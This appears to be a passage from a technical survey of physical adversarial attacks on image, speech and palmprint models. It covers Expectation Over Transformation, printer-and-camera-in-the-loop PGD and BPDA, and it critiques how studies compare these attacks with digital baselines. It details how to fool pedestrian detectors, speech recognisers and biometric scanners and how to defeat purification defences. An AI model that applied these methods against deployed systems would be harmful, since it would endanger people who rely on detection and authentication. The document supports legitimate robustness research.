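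The inequality also compares losses, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose there are three classes and one attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and the other two with 0.30 each. The cross-entropy loss is 0.92, but the model is still right. Another attack leaves the correct class with 0.45 and one wrong class with 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the model is wrong. An end-to-end attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore fool the model on fewer images than a digital attack does. The inequality applies to success rates only if the attacker maximises the success rate itself, or a loss that is always higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, such as the Carlini-Wagner loss.

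An inaccurate model of T can also make the end-to-end attack worse than the baseline. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who expects full averaging chooses (ε, ε). If the real blur is mild, this gains only ε, while the digital attack gains 2.5ε. If the attacker's model of T predicts the loss to within η for every allowed perturbation, the end-to-end optimum under that model can fall short of the digital attack by at most 2η, because the model may overestimate the loss for one perturbation and underestimate it for the other, each by up to η. The end-to-end attack is therefore guaranteed to beat the digital attack only if its predicted advantage exceeds 2η. When T varies between photographs, no fixed model can be accurate, so many attackers average over random transforms.

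Even with a perfect model, PGD may not find the best perturbation. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, as *MetaCloak-JPEG* explains. This makes the Jacobian zero, so the end-to-end gradient vanishes even though strong perturbations may exist. A transform can therefore look like a defence. Guo and colleagues argued that JPEG compression was a very effective defence, but Shin and Song bypassed it by making JPEG differentiable, according to *Keep It Real* (2025).

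The straight-through estimator avoids the vanishing gradient by replacing D with the identity, but it does not solve the two-pixel problem. Under full averaging, its gradient is still (3, −2), so the attacker chooses (ε, −ε) and gains nothing. Xu and colleagues, who use this method for printed images, argue that the gradient's sign is always accurate because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching pixel in the photograph. This argument holds for transforms that treat each pixel separately but fails when strong blur mixes pixels, and Xu and colleagues note that misaligned pixels would also break it.

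Too few steps can weaken an attack, just as a bad gradient can. Bouzidi and colleagues used PGD to optimise the settings of a simulated camera blur. A combined score for detecting and tracking pedestrians fell from 52.03 before optimisation to 49.51 after five steps and 39.85 after 100. Comparing the five-step attack with a strong digital baseline would have underestimated how much the blur could lower the score.

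An end-to-end attacker can guard against a poor search by starting from the finished digital perturbation and keeping the image with the highest loss after T. If the model of T is accurate, the result cannot have a lower loss than the baseline. The comparison may still be unequal, because this attacker runs two searches and the baseline runs one.

### Why transform-then-attack can look stronger

A transform-then-attack baseline may beat a physical attack because its perturbation never passes through the transform. In the two-pixel example, the baseline attacker blurs the image and then adds (ε, −ε), gaining the full 5ε on top of any effect of the blur. The end-to-end attacker gains only ε under full averaging and 2.5ε under mild blur.

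This advantage holds for any transform, such as blur, that never increases the largest pixel difference between two images. If |δᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel, then T(x + δ) differs from T(x) by at most ε at every pixel. Transform-then-attack can therefore produce every image that the end-to-end attack can, and usually many others. For the same ε, the best transform-then-attack result is at least as strong as the best end-to-end result, which is at least as strong as attack-then-transform. The first comparison can fail for transforms that enlarge differences, such as an increase in contrast.

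Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) show how much the order of compression and attack can matter in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they compressed the images with JPEG and then applied FGSM, accuracy fell from 79.26% to 8.46%. When they applied FGSM before compression, accuracy was 45.86%. They conclude that compression moves images closer to the boundaries between classes, which makes them easier to attack.

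The difference between the two orders is weak evidence for that explanation, since compression also damages the perturbation in one order and not in the other. A better test is to compare FGSM on compressed and uncompressed images at the same ε, but the paper reports conflicting numbers for this. Accuracy under plain FGSM at ε = 0.03 is 23.4% in the text and 10.03% in the results table, and another table gives 10.03% for ε = 0.06. With PGD, the results table shows accuracy on this network rising from 0.01% without compression to 4.73% with it, which is the opposite of amplification. The paper describes the budgets as identical, but its default settings give PGD five steps at ε = 2/255 (about 0.008) on uncompressed images and ten steps at ε = 0.02 on compressed ones.

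This attacker needs access to the image after compression, whatever effect the compression has. Someone who controls software between the decoder and the classifier may have that access, but someone who can only upload a photograph or hold up a printed sign does not.

*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) made a similar comparison with rendered 3D objects. Changing the pixels after rendering fooled the classifier AlexNet on 100% of objects, with an average change of 0.0057 on the 0 to 1 scale. Changing the surface, lighting and material together before rendering fooled it on 94.42%, with an average change of 0.0181. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce the pixel perturbations by adjusting the physical scene. The pixel attack was stronger because it could produce images that no available change to the scene could.

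A projector has similar limits. Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, point out that a perturbation computed on the camera image may require light in a shadow or more brightness than the projector can supply. Even a perfect method for computing the projected image from the camera image could not produce such a perturbation.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The simplest fair test runs the same attack twice and changes only whether the search includes T. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) does this with two existing attacks that place a printed or projected patch in a scene. It compares patches learned and applied digitally, patches learned digitally and applied physically, and patches learned and applied physically. In the last two cases the patch is applied physically, so comparing them shows the value of learning it in the physical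 world.

Both attacks need the same ε, measured at the same point, either in the attacker's file or in the image the model receives. An attack that changes physical settings may allow only the second, since a pixel limit has no direct equivalent for the angle of a lamp. To compare pixel attacks with physical ones, Zeng and colleagues limited the change in the rendered image. Huang and Ling limited the change in the captured image for their projector attack. Both perturbations must also enter at the same place. If the physical attack starts before the camera, a baseline that alters pixels after the camera should be reported only as an attack with greater access.

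Two attacks with the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the model, because some attacks use several per step and others add restarts. An attack that averages over 30 random transforms at each of ten steps needs 300 gradient evaluations, so the PGD baseline should also get 300, for more steps or restarts. Bouzidi and colleagues gave their digital attacks 50 steps and let them perturb one video frame at a time, while their simulated physical attacks had 100 steps and three frames. Their results therefore cannot show which kind of attack is stronger when both have the same number of steps and frames.

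The baseline also needs tuning for the setting where it will be compared. Sitawarin and colleagues found that good settings usually reduced the required perturbation by a factor of about 1.5, and once by a factor of 15, and that the best settings depended on the preprocessing. They also tuned the attacks that ignored preprocessing, so poor settings do not explain the gaps in their results. For a PGD baseline, this means choosing the step size and loss function by how well the attack succeeds after T on a separate set of images. The search for each perturbation should still ignore T, or the baseline becomes a partly end-to-end attack. Both attacks should also use the same code and return the best image they find.

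Finally, researchers should measure success after the real transform, not after the model of it that the end-to-end attack used in its search. Testing on that model would favour the end-to-end attack, and testing on digital files would favour the baseline. Xu and colleagues compared PGD with and without a real printer and camera in the loop on six images at ε = 4/255. On digital files, the network correctly classified none of the images from digital PGD and three of those from the in-loop attack. After printing and photographing, it correctly classified three of the digital PGD images and none of the in-loop ones.

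## Optimising over many transforms at once: Expectation Over Transformation

The physical transform varies from one photograph to the next, so Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) maximises the average loss over many random transforms instead of the loss under one fixed transform. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle from most angles.

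### The objective and what replaces the pixel budget

The attacker first chooses a distribution of transforms, such as rotations of up to 22.5° combined with small changes in brightness. With the usual L-infinity budget, the problem is then

max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of E[ J(t(x + δ), y) ]

where t is a transform drawn at random from the distribution and E is the average over all draws. The inequality for a fixed transform also holds for this average.

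Athalye and colleagues used a targeted version with a different limit on the perturbation. For a target class y_t and an altered image x′, they maximised

E[ log P(y_t | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

The first term rewards confidence in the target class. The second replaces the pixel budget with a penalty on the difference between the altered and original images after both have gone through the same transform. This difference is measured in LAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. A larger λ makes the perturbation fainter but less effective. The only remaining hard limit is the valid range of pixel values.

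EOT measures the distance after the transform because the attacker may not control the image directly. With a 3D object, the attacker edits the texture, a flat colour pattern wrapped around the object, but the classifier receives a picture of the object in some pose. The distance therefore needs to reflect how different that picture looks. An EOT result with this kind of limit is hard to compare with a PGD result at ε = 8, because the two limits apply to different quantities at different stages.

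### Estimating the gradient by sampling

The attacker cannot compute the average over infinitely many transforms exactly. But the distribution of t does not depend on δ, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇_δ E[ J(t(x + δ), y) ] = E[ D_tᵀ ∇_z J(z, y) ], with z = t(x + δ)

D_t is the Jacobian of t. The attacker draws K transforms, backpropagates through each, and averages the K gradients. Quadrupling K halves the typical random error of this estimate. Inside BIM or PGD, the loop is:

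```
δ ← 0 for BIM, or a random point within the budget for PGD
repeat N times:
    G ← 0
    repeat K times:
        draw a new random transform t
        G ← G + ∇_δ J(t(x + δ), y) / K
    δ ← δ + α · sign(G)
    clip δ to the budget and x + δ to the valid range
return x + δ
```

For 3D objects, t includes rendering. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so t(x) = Mx + b and the Jacobian is M. Athalye and colleagues modified a renderer to supply the information needed for M and b in each pose. They averaged over 40 poses per step. To save computation, they reused up to 32 poses from the previous step and drew at least 8 new ones.

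### Images, rendered objects and printed objects

Athalye and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network with randomly chosen target classes. They drew the transforms uniformly from these ranges, with colours on the 0 to 1 scale:

| | Flat images | Rendered objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | 0.9 to 1.4 times | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 | Distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | ±22.5° | Any | Any |
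| Shift | Any within the frame | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| Brightness, added | ±0.05 | | ±0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | | | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Error per colour channel | | | ±0.15 added, 0.7 to 1.3 multiplied |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0 to 0.1 | | 0 to 0.1 |

The last column also has to cover the printer's colour errors, because colours varied noticeably from one 3D print to the next. Athalye and colleagues included a wide range of these errors in the distribution instead of measuring them precisely.

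| Test | Adversarial examples | Views of each | Classified as target | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| Rendered objects | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 | 59% | 10% |

The network correctly classified about 70% of the transformed clean images and renderings, and all photographs of the unaltered prints. The 200 rendered examples paired each of ten objects with 20 targets. Their success rates had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points and a long tail of low rates. When the network did not classify the turtle as a "rifle", it most often chose "revolver".

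Perturbations had to be more visible to be robust to more transforms. The average LAB distance per pixel was about 100 times larger for the rendered objects than for the flat images.

These experiments showed that one object can fool a classifier from many angles, which earlier work had put in doubt. They compare EOT's results with clean images, not with an attack that ignores the transforms, so they do not measure how much EOT adds. The physical evidence comes from only two objects, which the experimenters photographed while walking around them, so the views are not a random sample.

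### When a good average hides a failure

In the two-pixel example, the loss rises with 3x₁ − 2x₂, and a blur mixes the pixels before they reach the model. Suppose the blur is equally likely to be strong (full averaging) or mild. The end-to-end gradients are (0.5, 0.5) under strong blur and (1.75, −0.75) under mild blur, and their average is (1.125, −0.125). EOT therefore raises the first pixel and lowers the second.

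| Perturbation | Gain, strong blur | Gain, mild blur | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, −ε), chosen by EOT | 0 | 2.5ε | 1.25ε |
| (ε, ε) | ε | ε | ε |

The perturbation with the better average, (ε, −ε), has no effect when the blur is strong. An attacker who needs some effect every time can maximise the smallest gain instead, which gives (ε, ε). EOT would also choose (ε, ε) if the attacker expected strong blur with a probability above 0.6. If both conditions are equally likely, EOT chooses (ε, −ε), as the plain digital attack does, and so has no advantage over it.

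The number of draws per step also matters. The average gradient of the second pixel is −0.125, but each draw gives either +0.5 or −0.75. With one draw per step, the sign is wrong half the time, and the pixel wanders instead of settling at −ε. The averaged gradient has the wrong sign in 17% of steps with 10 draws and 8% with 40. Averaging the signs instead of the gradients would fail with any number of draws, because the positive and negative signs cancel on average.

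The choice of loss function can make it more or less likely that a good average hides failures under some transforms. Suppose a model has two classes and the transform has two equally likely settings. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 in the first setting and 0.9 in the second, so it fools the model half the time. Another gives it a probability of 0.4 in both settings, so it always fools the model. An untargeted attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first perturbation, because its average loss is 2.36, against 0.92 for the second. A targeted attack that maximises the average log-probability of the wrong class selects the second, because its average is −0.51, against −1.16 for the first. Athalye and colleagues use this targeted objective.

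Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPatch*, tried to reduce such failures directly. They optimised a clothing pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors, using simulated street scenes with varied walking motions, positions and lighting. Because a pattern with a strong average can still fail in individual frames, they added a penalty for differences in the detector's confidence between consecutive frames. Against YOLOv5, the pattern succeeded 84.95% of the time with this penalty and 74.52% without it. Removing the walking motion from the optimisation had a larger effect, lowering success to 59.83%. All three figures are averages, so they do not show whether the remaining failures are concentrated in particular conditions.

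### Perturbations fitted to particular transforms

EOT normally seeks the same wrong answer under every transform. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, instead gave each transform its own target. They looked for a single δ that minimises

E[ J(T(x + δ; θ₁), y₁) + J(T(x + δ; θ₂), y₂) + J(T(x + δ; θ₃), y₃) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Each θ is a random setting close to one of three chosen values, and each y is the target class for that value. For example, the model might classify the same file as one class at about half size, another at full size and a third at one and a half times the size. Averaging over the random settings makes each target robust to small variations in the scale factor, here up to 0.1 either way.

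They tested 1,000 images at ε = 8 and gave PGD 500 steps, enough to move a pixel by about 8ε in total. On a ResNet-50, PGD reached the intended class in 96.06% of cases on average across the three sizes, and FGSM in 0.13%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would succeed about 0.1% of the time. FGSM is also weak at reaching a particular class without any transform, so the transforms alone do not explain the gap. The results still show that FGSM's advantage in the 2016 printed-photograph experiment does not carry over to targeted attacks that optimise through the transform.

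The paper's main results table gives a success rate of 95.17% for the same PGD setting, with 87.20% near half size, 98.70% near full size and 99.60% near one and a half times the size. Tan and colleagues found that adding more targets, up to 25 in one perturbation, lowered the success rate on all three networks they examined, most quickly on a vision transformer.

An attacker can also optimise for the correct output under some transforms, so that the image looks harmless in an ordinary test. Tan and colleagues did this with Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects. Their perturbation hid 89.41% of objects at zoom factors of 2.0 to 2.5, while detection accuracy stayed at 94.36% outside that range. A single test at normal size would have missed the attack. Researchers who compare a physical attack with a PGD baseline should therefore report success for each condition as well as the average.

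### Echo as a transform

Speech recognition provides a second test of EOT, because an attack played through a loudspeaker has to survive the echo of the room. The room impulse response h describes what a microphone records after a single sharp click, which is the direct sound followed by its reflections. For any other sound x, the recording is the convolution of x with h:

x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m), summed over m

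Suppose the direct sound arrives at full strength and one echo follows a sample later at half strength. A perturbation of (2, −1, 0) then becomes (2, 0, −0.5), because the echo of the first change cancels the second. Echo mixes neighbouring values, as blur does, and can undo a perturbation computed for the clean file. Its gradient is simple, unlike that of JPEG compression, because the derivative of x_h(n) with respect to x(m) is h(n − m).

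Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, averaged the loss over 615 recorded room responses and added random noise. They restricted the perturbation to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a band that playback distorted less. They hid three short phrases in two music clips and played the results from half a metre away. All six combinations worked in ten out of ten plays, whereas an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner had succeeded on files but never over the air. However, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions of each recording and reported the one with the faintest perturbation among those that always worked. Because they selected for a 100% success rate, that rate does not estimate how often a newly computed example would succeed.

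*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) simulates the rooms instead of recording them, varying their size, reverberation and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. *Robust Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Schönherr, Zeiler and colleagues, 2019) takes the same approach and tests it in real rooms. Its attack, Imperio, makes the convolution that adds the room's echo the first layer of the network, so that ordinary backpropagation accounts for the echo. Imperio samples a new simulated room every ten steps, for up to 2,000 steps.

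Imperio's evaluation compares two distributions of rooms but has no run without room responses, so it does not measure how much they help. The generic distribution covered rooms 2 to 15 metres long and wide with up to one second of reverberation, and the adapted one covered only rooms similar to the laboratory used for testing. For perturbed speech, the word error rate against the attacker's phrase was 42.2% with generic rooms and 65.0% with adapted ones, where 0% means that the system transcribed exactly that phrase. Schönherr and colleagues conclude that the generic attack works better. But an attacker needs the whole phrase, and across speech, music and birdsong each version achieved this with six of 60 recordings.

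Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared attacks with and without simulated rooms. They attacked 50 speech recordings with four target phrases each. The attacks with rooms passed eight copies of the sound through different simulated rooms at every step, and added noise and random delays. The "plain" attacks in the table limit the size of the perturbation, while the "masked" ones are designed to hide it beneath louder sounds. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a fainter perturbation.

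| Attack | Rooms in the loop | Signal-to-noise ratio | Word error, simulated rooms | Word error, real room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 22.74 dB | 100% | 98.96% |
| Plain | Yes | 15.64 dB | 36.54% | 94.80% |
| Masked | No | 7.06 dB | 100% | 99.95% |
| Masked | Yes | 3.60 dB | 26.44% | 97.40% |

In simulation, the attacks always failed without room sampling and often succeeded with it. The attacks with rooms also used more noise; for the plain version, the noise had about five times as much power. Loudness alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the masked attack without rooms was louder than the plain attack with rooms and still never produced the target phrase.

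In a real office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone, almost all of the gain disappeared, and none of the four attacks ever produced the full phrase. (The paper's table of these results swaps 94.80% and 99.95%, but its text and two other tables assign 94.80% to the plain attack with rooms.) EOT protects an attack only against the transforms that the attacker includes, and Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out relevant distortions, such as those of the loudspeaker and microphone.

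Narrowing the distribution helped here, in contrast to Imperio. For the phrase "Please open the door", restricting the simulated reverberation time to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds lowered the word error rate in the office from 95.03% to 74.82%, and 8.4% of attempts produced the exact phrase. Ettenhofer and colleagues found this range by trying several in the same office, so an attacker would need access to the room or a good estimate of its reverberation time. The two studies used different speech recognisers, rooms and equipment, so comparing them does not show whether a broad or a narrow distribution is better in general.

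A fixed set of sampled transforms can also lead to overfitting. With new rooms generated at every step, 86.16% of simulated playbacks produced the exact phrase, compared with 45.71% for a fixed pool of 128 rooms and 18.36% for a fixed pool of 32. The fixed-pool runs appear to have used one room per step instead of eight, which may explain part of their lower success rates but not the difference between the two pools.

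### A palmprint patch from 2026

*CAAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, April 2026) used EOT to optimise a printed patch that makes palmprint scanners misidentify people. One cross-shaped patch has to work on every hand, so the objective averages over palm images as well as over random changes in brightness and sensor noise. A small network adjusts the patch's position, angle, size and contrast for each palm, and a separate feature extractor helps push the image away from the person's identity.

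Removing these components in turn gave the following success rates against three palmprint networks, in digital tests:

| Components | CCNet | CO3Net | CompNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.79% | 57.59% | 35.79% |
| Random capture changes only | 65.46% | 57.29% | 35.94% |
| Adjustment to each palm only | 97.43% | 97.52% | 89.52% |
| Adjustment and feature extractor | 97.82% | 97.47% | 84.09% |
| All three | 99.83% | 99.60% | 99.80% |

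The random capture changes did not help consistently. On their own, they had almost no effect. Adding them to the other two components raised success on CompNet by nearly 16 percentage points and on the other networks by about two, but adding them to the adjustment network alone lowered success on CompNet from 89.52% to 84.53%.

The adjustment to each palm accounts for most of the improvement. The paper's PGD baseline, a square patch, succeeded on 80.84%, 87.58% and 51.36% of the same images. The full attack easily beats this baseline, but the version with only random capture changes does worse than PGD on all three networks. The gap between the full attack and PGD is therefore poor evidence that sampling transforms helps.

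The ablation may also underestimate that benefit, because the random changes are meant to help with real cameras and the paper's test procedure places the patch on the image without them. Liu and colleagues printed the patch and photographed it on ten people's hands, but only with the full attack. They took 20 photographs per person for each type of attack and counted a person as successfully attacked if at least one photograph fooled the network. With that many attempts, the success rate can be high even if each attempt rarely works, as with repeated random starts.

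## Printed images with the printer and camera inside the attack loop

An attacker who owns the printer and camera can use them in the attack instead of simulating them. Xu and colleagues printed the image after every step of PGD, photographed the print and computed the next step from the photograph. They also ran PGD on the digital file alone, with the same budget, step size and number of steps. This makes their experiment the most closely matched comparison between attack-then-transform and end-to-end optimisation for printed images.

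### Backpropagating through a printer

A photograph lets the attacker measure the loss after the transform, but a printer and camera provide no Jacobian D to backpropagate through. The straight-through estimator replaces D with the identity. Xu and colleagues implement it with the stop-gradient operation, sg, which returns its input unchanged but which the software treats as a constant when it computes gradients. The network receives

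(x + δ) + sg[ T(x + δ) − (x + δ) ]

In the forward pass, x + δ cancels out and leaves T(x + δ), the real photograph. In the backward pass, the bracket is a constant, so only x + δ contributes to the derivative, which is 1 for every pixel. If a pixel is 100 in the file and 130 in the photograph, the bracket is 30 and the network receives 130. The attacker then uses the gradient at 130 to change the pixel in the file.

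The resulting gradient is ∇_z J(z, y) at z = T(x + δ), the photograph. The digital attack evaluates the same expression at the file, x + δ. If a model's gradient had the same signs everywhere, the two attacks would take identical steps. Any benefit must therefore come from the network responding differently to changes in the photograph than to changes in the file.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville proposed the estimator in 2013 for training networks with stochastic neurons. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied it to adversarial attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Several of the defences processed the image before classifying it, for example with JPEG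 compression. The processed image resembled the original, so the attackers could treat this step as the identity function in the backward pass. One set of such defences had kept accuracy above 60% in its developers' tests, but the new attacks reduced the accuracy of the strongest to zero.

Their general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), keeps the real transform in the forward pass and uses any similar differentiable function in the backward pass. The attack library in *advertorch v0.1* (2019) needs one line of code to set up BPDA with the identity function as the substitute. Using the substitute in both passes made the attack far weaker against one defence and useless against another, which is a reason to photograph real prints instead of simulating them. Athalye and colleagues also warn that BPDA often needs more steps than an exact gradient, because each step is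 slightly wrong. Extra steps are easy to run in software, but with a real printer each one requires another print.

### Six images and 113 printouts

Xu and colleagues based their set-up on the 2016 printed-photograph experiment. They took six ImageNet images from different categories, cropped them to 300 by 300 pixels and printed them together on a colour laser printer at 600 dots per inch. They photographed each sheet with a handheld iPhone 13 Pro. Software used markers on the page to correct the perspective and extract the images, which then went to a ResNet-50.

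The attacks were untargeted and maximised cross-entropy. FGSM took one step of size ε, and PGD took 12 steps of 1/255 from a random start. One of the 113 sheets showed the clean images. Each of the four budgets had 14 sheets with the printer in the loop and 14 without it. Each set of 14 showed PGD's random starting point, the images after each of its 12 steps, and the FGSM images. The last PGD sheet showed the images after the final update, so the photograph used to test the attack had not been used to optimise it.

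The table shows how many of six images the network classified correctly. The network classified five of the clean images correctly, both as files and as photographs.

| Attack and ε | Digital attack, file | Digital attack, photograph | In-loop attack, file | In-loop attack, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
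| FGSM, 16/255 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

At every budget, each version of PGD did better in the setting it was optimised for. At 2/255, the classifier got as many digital files right under the in-loop attack as it did with no attack, but only two photographs of the prints. Putting the printer in the loop made the attack more effective on printed images in seven of the eight comparisons and made no difference in the eighth.

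The FGSM results suggest that even one photograph is useful. In-loop FGSM computes a single gradient, at the photograph of the clean sheet, and it beat digital FGSM on printed images at three of the four budgets. A PGD attacker could also use just one photograph, by measuring T(x) − x once from the clean sheet and keeping that difference fixed for all 12 steps. Xu and colleagues did not test this attack, but comparing it with the full loop would show how much the repeated printing adds.

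Digital PGD needed at most two steps to make the network misclassify all six files. Further steps kept raising the loss on the files, but the loss on the prints never reached the level associated with zero accuracy. In-loop PGD at ε = 16/255 reached zero accuracy on the prints after five steps. Digital PGD may have done worse because, after two steps, it computes its gradient on files the network already misclassifies, which makes that gradient a poor guide to changing a photograph the network still classifies correctly.

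### How far six images go

The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is very uncertain. If the classifier's true accuracy on printed images from the in-loop attack were 39%, it would get all six images in a sample wrong one time in 20. In the PGD comparison at 4/255, three images went from correct to incorrect under the in-loop attack and none went the other way. If the two attacks were equally effective, three such changes would all favour the in-loop attack one time in eight. The other budgets show the same pattern, but they use the same six images, so they are not independent tests.

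Each printout was photographed only once, so the results do not show how reliably a finished print fools the network. Photographs vary even when nothing in the scene changes. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* compared photographs taken 30 seconds apart in a controlled laboratory. On average, 78% of pixels differed, and the largest difference in a pair averaged 75 on the 0 to 255 scale. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that counting an attack on a randomised defence as successful the first time it works can overstate the attack's strength. They retest saved images over up to 50 random runs, and a print experiment could similarly photograph each printout many times.

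The in-loop attack was tested on the same printer and phone that had guided it. An attacker can choose the printer but often not the victim's camera. The results on files suggest that the perturbations depend heavily on the equipment, since at 4/255 the network classified half of the images correctly when it received them directly as files. Testing the prints with a second phone would have shown how much of the advantage carries over to another camera.

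The number of steps is a problem mainly at the largest budget. Twelve steps of 1/255 cannot take a pixel from its original value to the edge of a 16/255 budget. From a random start, the allowed range is 32/255 wide, and only 37.5% of pixels start close enough to reach a given edge. A pixel whose gradient never changes sign ends, on average, 9.75/255 from its original value in the direction of the gradient. At 4/255, crossing the whole range takes only 8 of the 12 steps, so that comparison is more trustworthy. Still, a larger perturbation might not have improved the digital baseline's result at 16/255. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget, and its digital version also left two printed images correctly classified.

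Xu and colleagues expect stronger attacks, such as Auto-PGD or PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, to improve their in-loop results. The digital baseline might improve too, so a larger study should use the stronger attacks for both.

### When the gradient's sign is wrong

Xu and colleagues call the straight-through estimator the optimal method for FGSM and PGD, which use only the gradient's sign, because they believe the estimator always gets that sign right. It does if each pixel in the photograph depends only on the matching pixel in the file, and rises with it. If the transform mixes pixels, the true gradient for pixel i is

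D₁ᵢg₁ + D₂ᵢg₂ + … + Dₙᵢgₙ

where g is the gradient at the photograph and Dⱼᵢ is the effect of file pixel i on photograph pixel j. The estimator uses only the sign of gᵢ. This is guaranteed to be right only if Dᵢᵢ is positive and the pixel's own term, Dᵢᵢgᵢ, is larger in size than all the other terms combined.

In the two-pixel example, where g is (3, −2), mild blur meets this condition but full averaging does not. With full averaging, the second pixel's own term is −1 and the other term is 1.5, so the estimator moves that pixel in the wrong direction.

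Misalignment can do more damage than blur. Suppose a cropping error swaps the two pixels, so the photograph shows (x₂, x₁). The score is now 3x₂ − 2x₁, and the true gradient is (−2, 3). The estimator still gives (3, −2), which has both signs wrong. The attacker chooses (ε, −ε) and lowers the score by 5ε instead of raising it by 5ε.

Xu and colleagues report that their crops were not always exact, and suggest this as one reason the in-loop attack reached a much lower loss on paper than digital PGD did on files. Another possible reason is that a photographed print can show only a limited range of pixel values. Printers also imitate shades with patterns of dots, known as dithering, which adds a further complication because changing one pixel in the file may add or remove a dot beside the matching point on the paper. *Busting the Paper Ballot* notes that the 2016 experiment did not consider dithering.

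Xu and colleagues also argue that the approximation error should be small if the photograph looks similar to the file. But a transform can barely change an image and still have a Jacobian far from the identity. For example, averaging two pixels with values of 100 and 102 changes each by only 1, but every entry of the Jacobian D is 0.5.

Diffusion-based purifiers are a practical example of defences that add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative network, which returns a similar image without most of the perturbation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared BPDA with attacks that backpropagate through the purification process or a shortened version of it. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

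| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |

The second column has some advantage because it reports the stronger of PGD and AutoAttack for each defence, but the gaps are too large to dismiss. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a similar effect with a transform that imitates the retina's uneven sampling. PGD with the exact gradient always beat PGD with the identity in a test on only two images.

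*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the identity works fairly well for averaging, Gaussian and JPEG filters but is ineffective against diffusion-based purifiers. A sharp, well-aligned photograph of a print is probably closer to a mild filter than to a purifier. The in-loop attack succeeded, which suggests that enough of the signs were right, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how many.

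### Patches in a simulated street

Xu and colleagues also attacked an object detector in CARLA, a driving simulator whose renderer has no usable gradient. A patch in a street scene changes shape and position with the camera's view, so the identity function cannot match the patch's pixels to those in the image. They therefore used the simulator's image in the forward pass and a differentiable rendering of the patch in the backward pass. They measured success with AP50, an average precision score that counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. A patch with no limit on pixel changes lowered AP50 from 43.29% to zero, and one limited to changes of 8/255 lowered it to 4.22%.

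These results show that a faint patch can work when the attacker optimises through the simulator, but they lack a matched baseline. The only patch optimised without the estimator had no pixel budget, so the results do not show how a digital patch limited to 8/255 would have performed. The attack also used Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, instead of PGD.

Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *UNDREAM*, extended the approach from flat patches to objects of any shape. Their software renders the scene in Unreal Engine, a realistic game engine, and passes the gradient to a separate differentiable renderer, which updates the object's surface. PGD reduced classification accuracy from 100% to 33.0% with a budget of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, and to 9.5% with no limit (a budget of 255). They report no success rates for textures optimised outside the simulator, so the gain from including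 it in the loop remains unmeasured. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) also combines two renderers, but it uses the simplified one for the attacked surface, so the forward pass is only approximate where accuracy matters most.

### Fewer prints, or none

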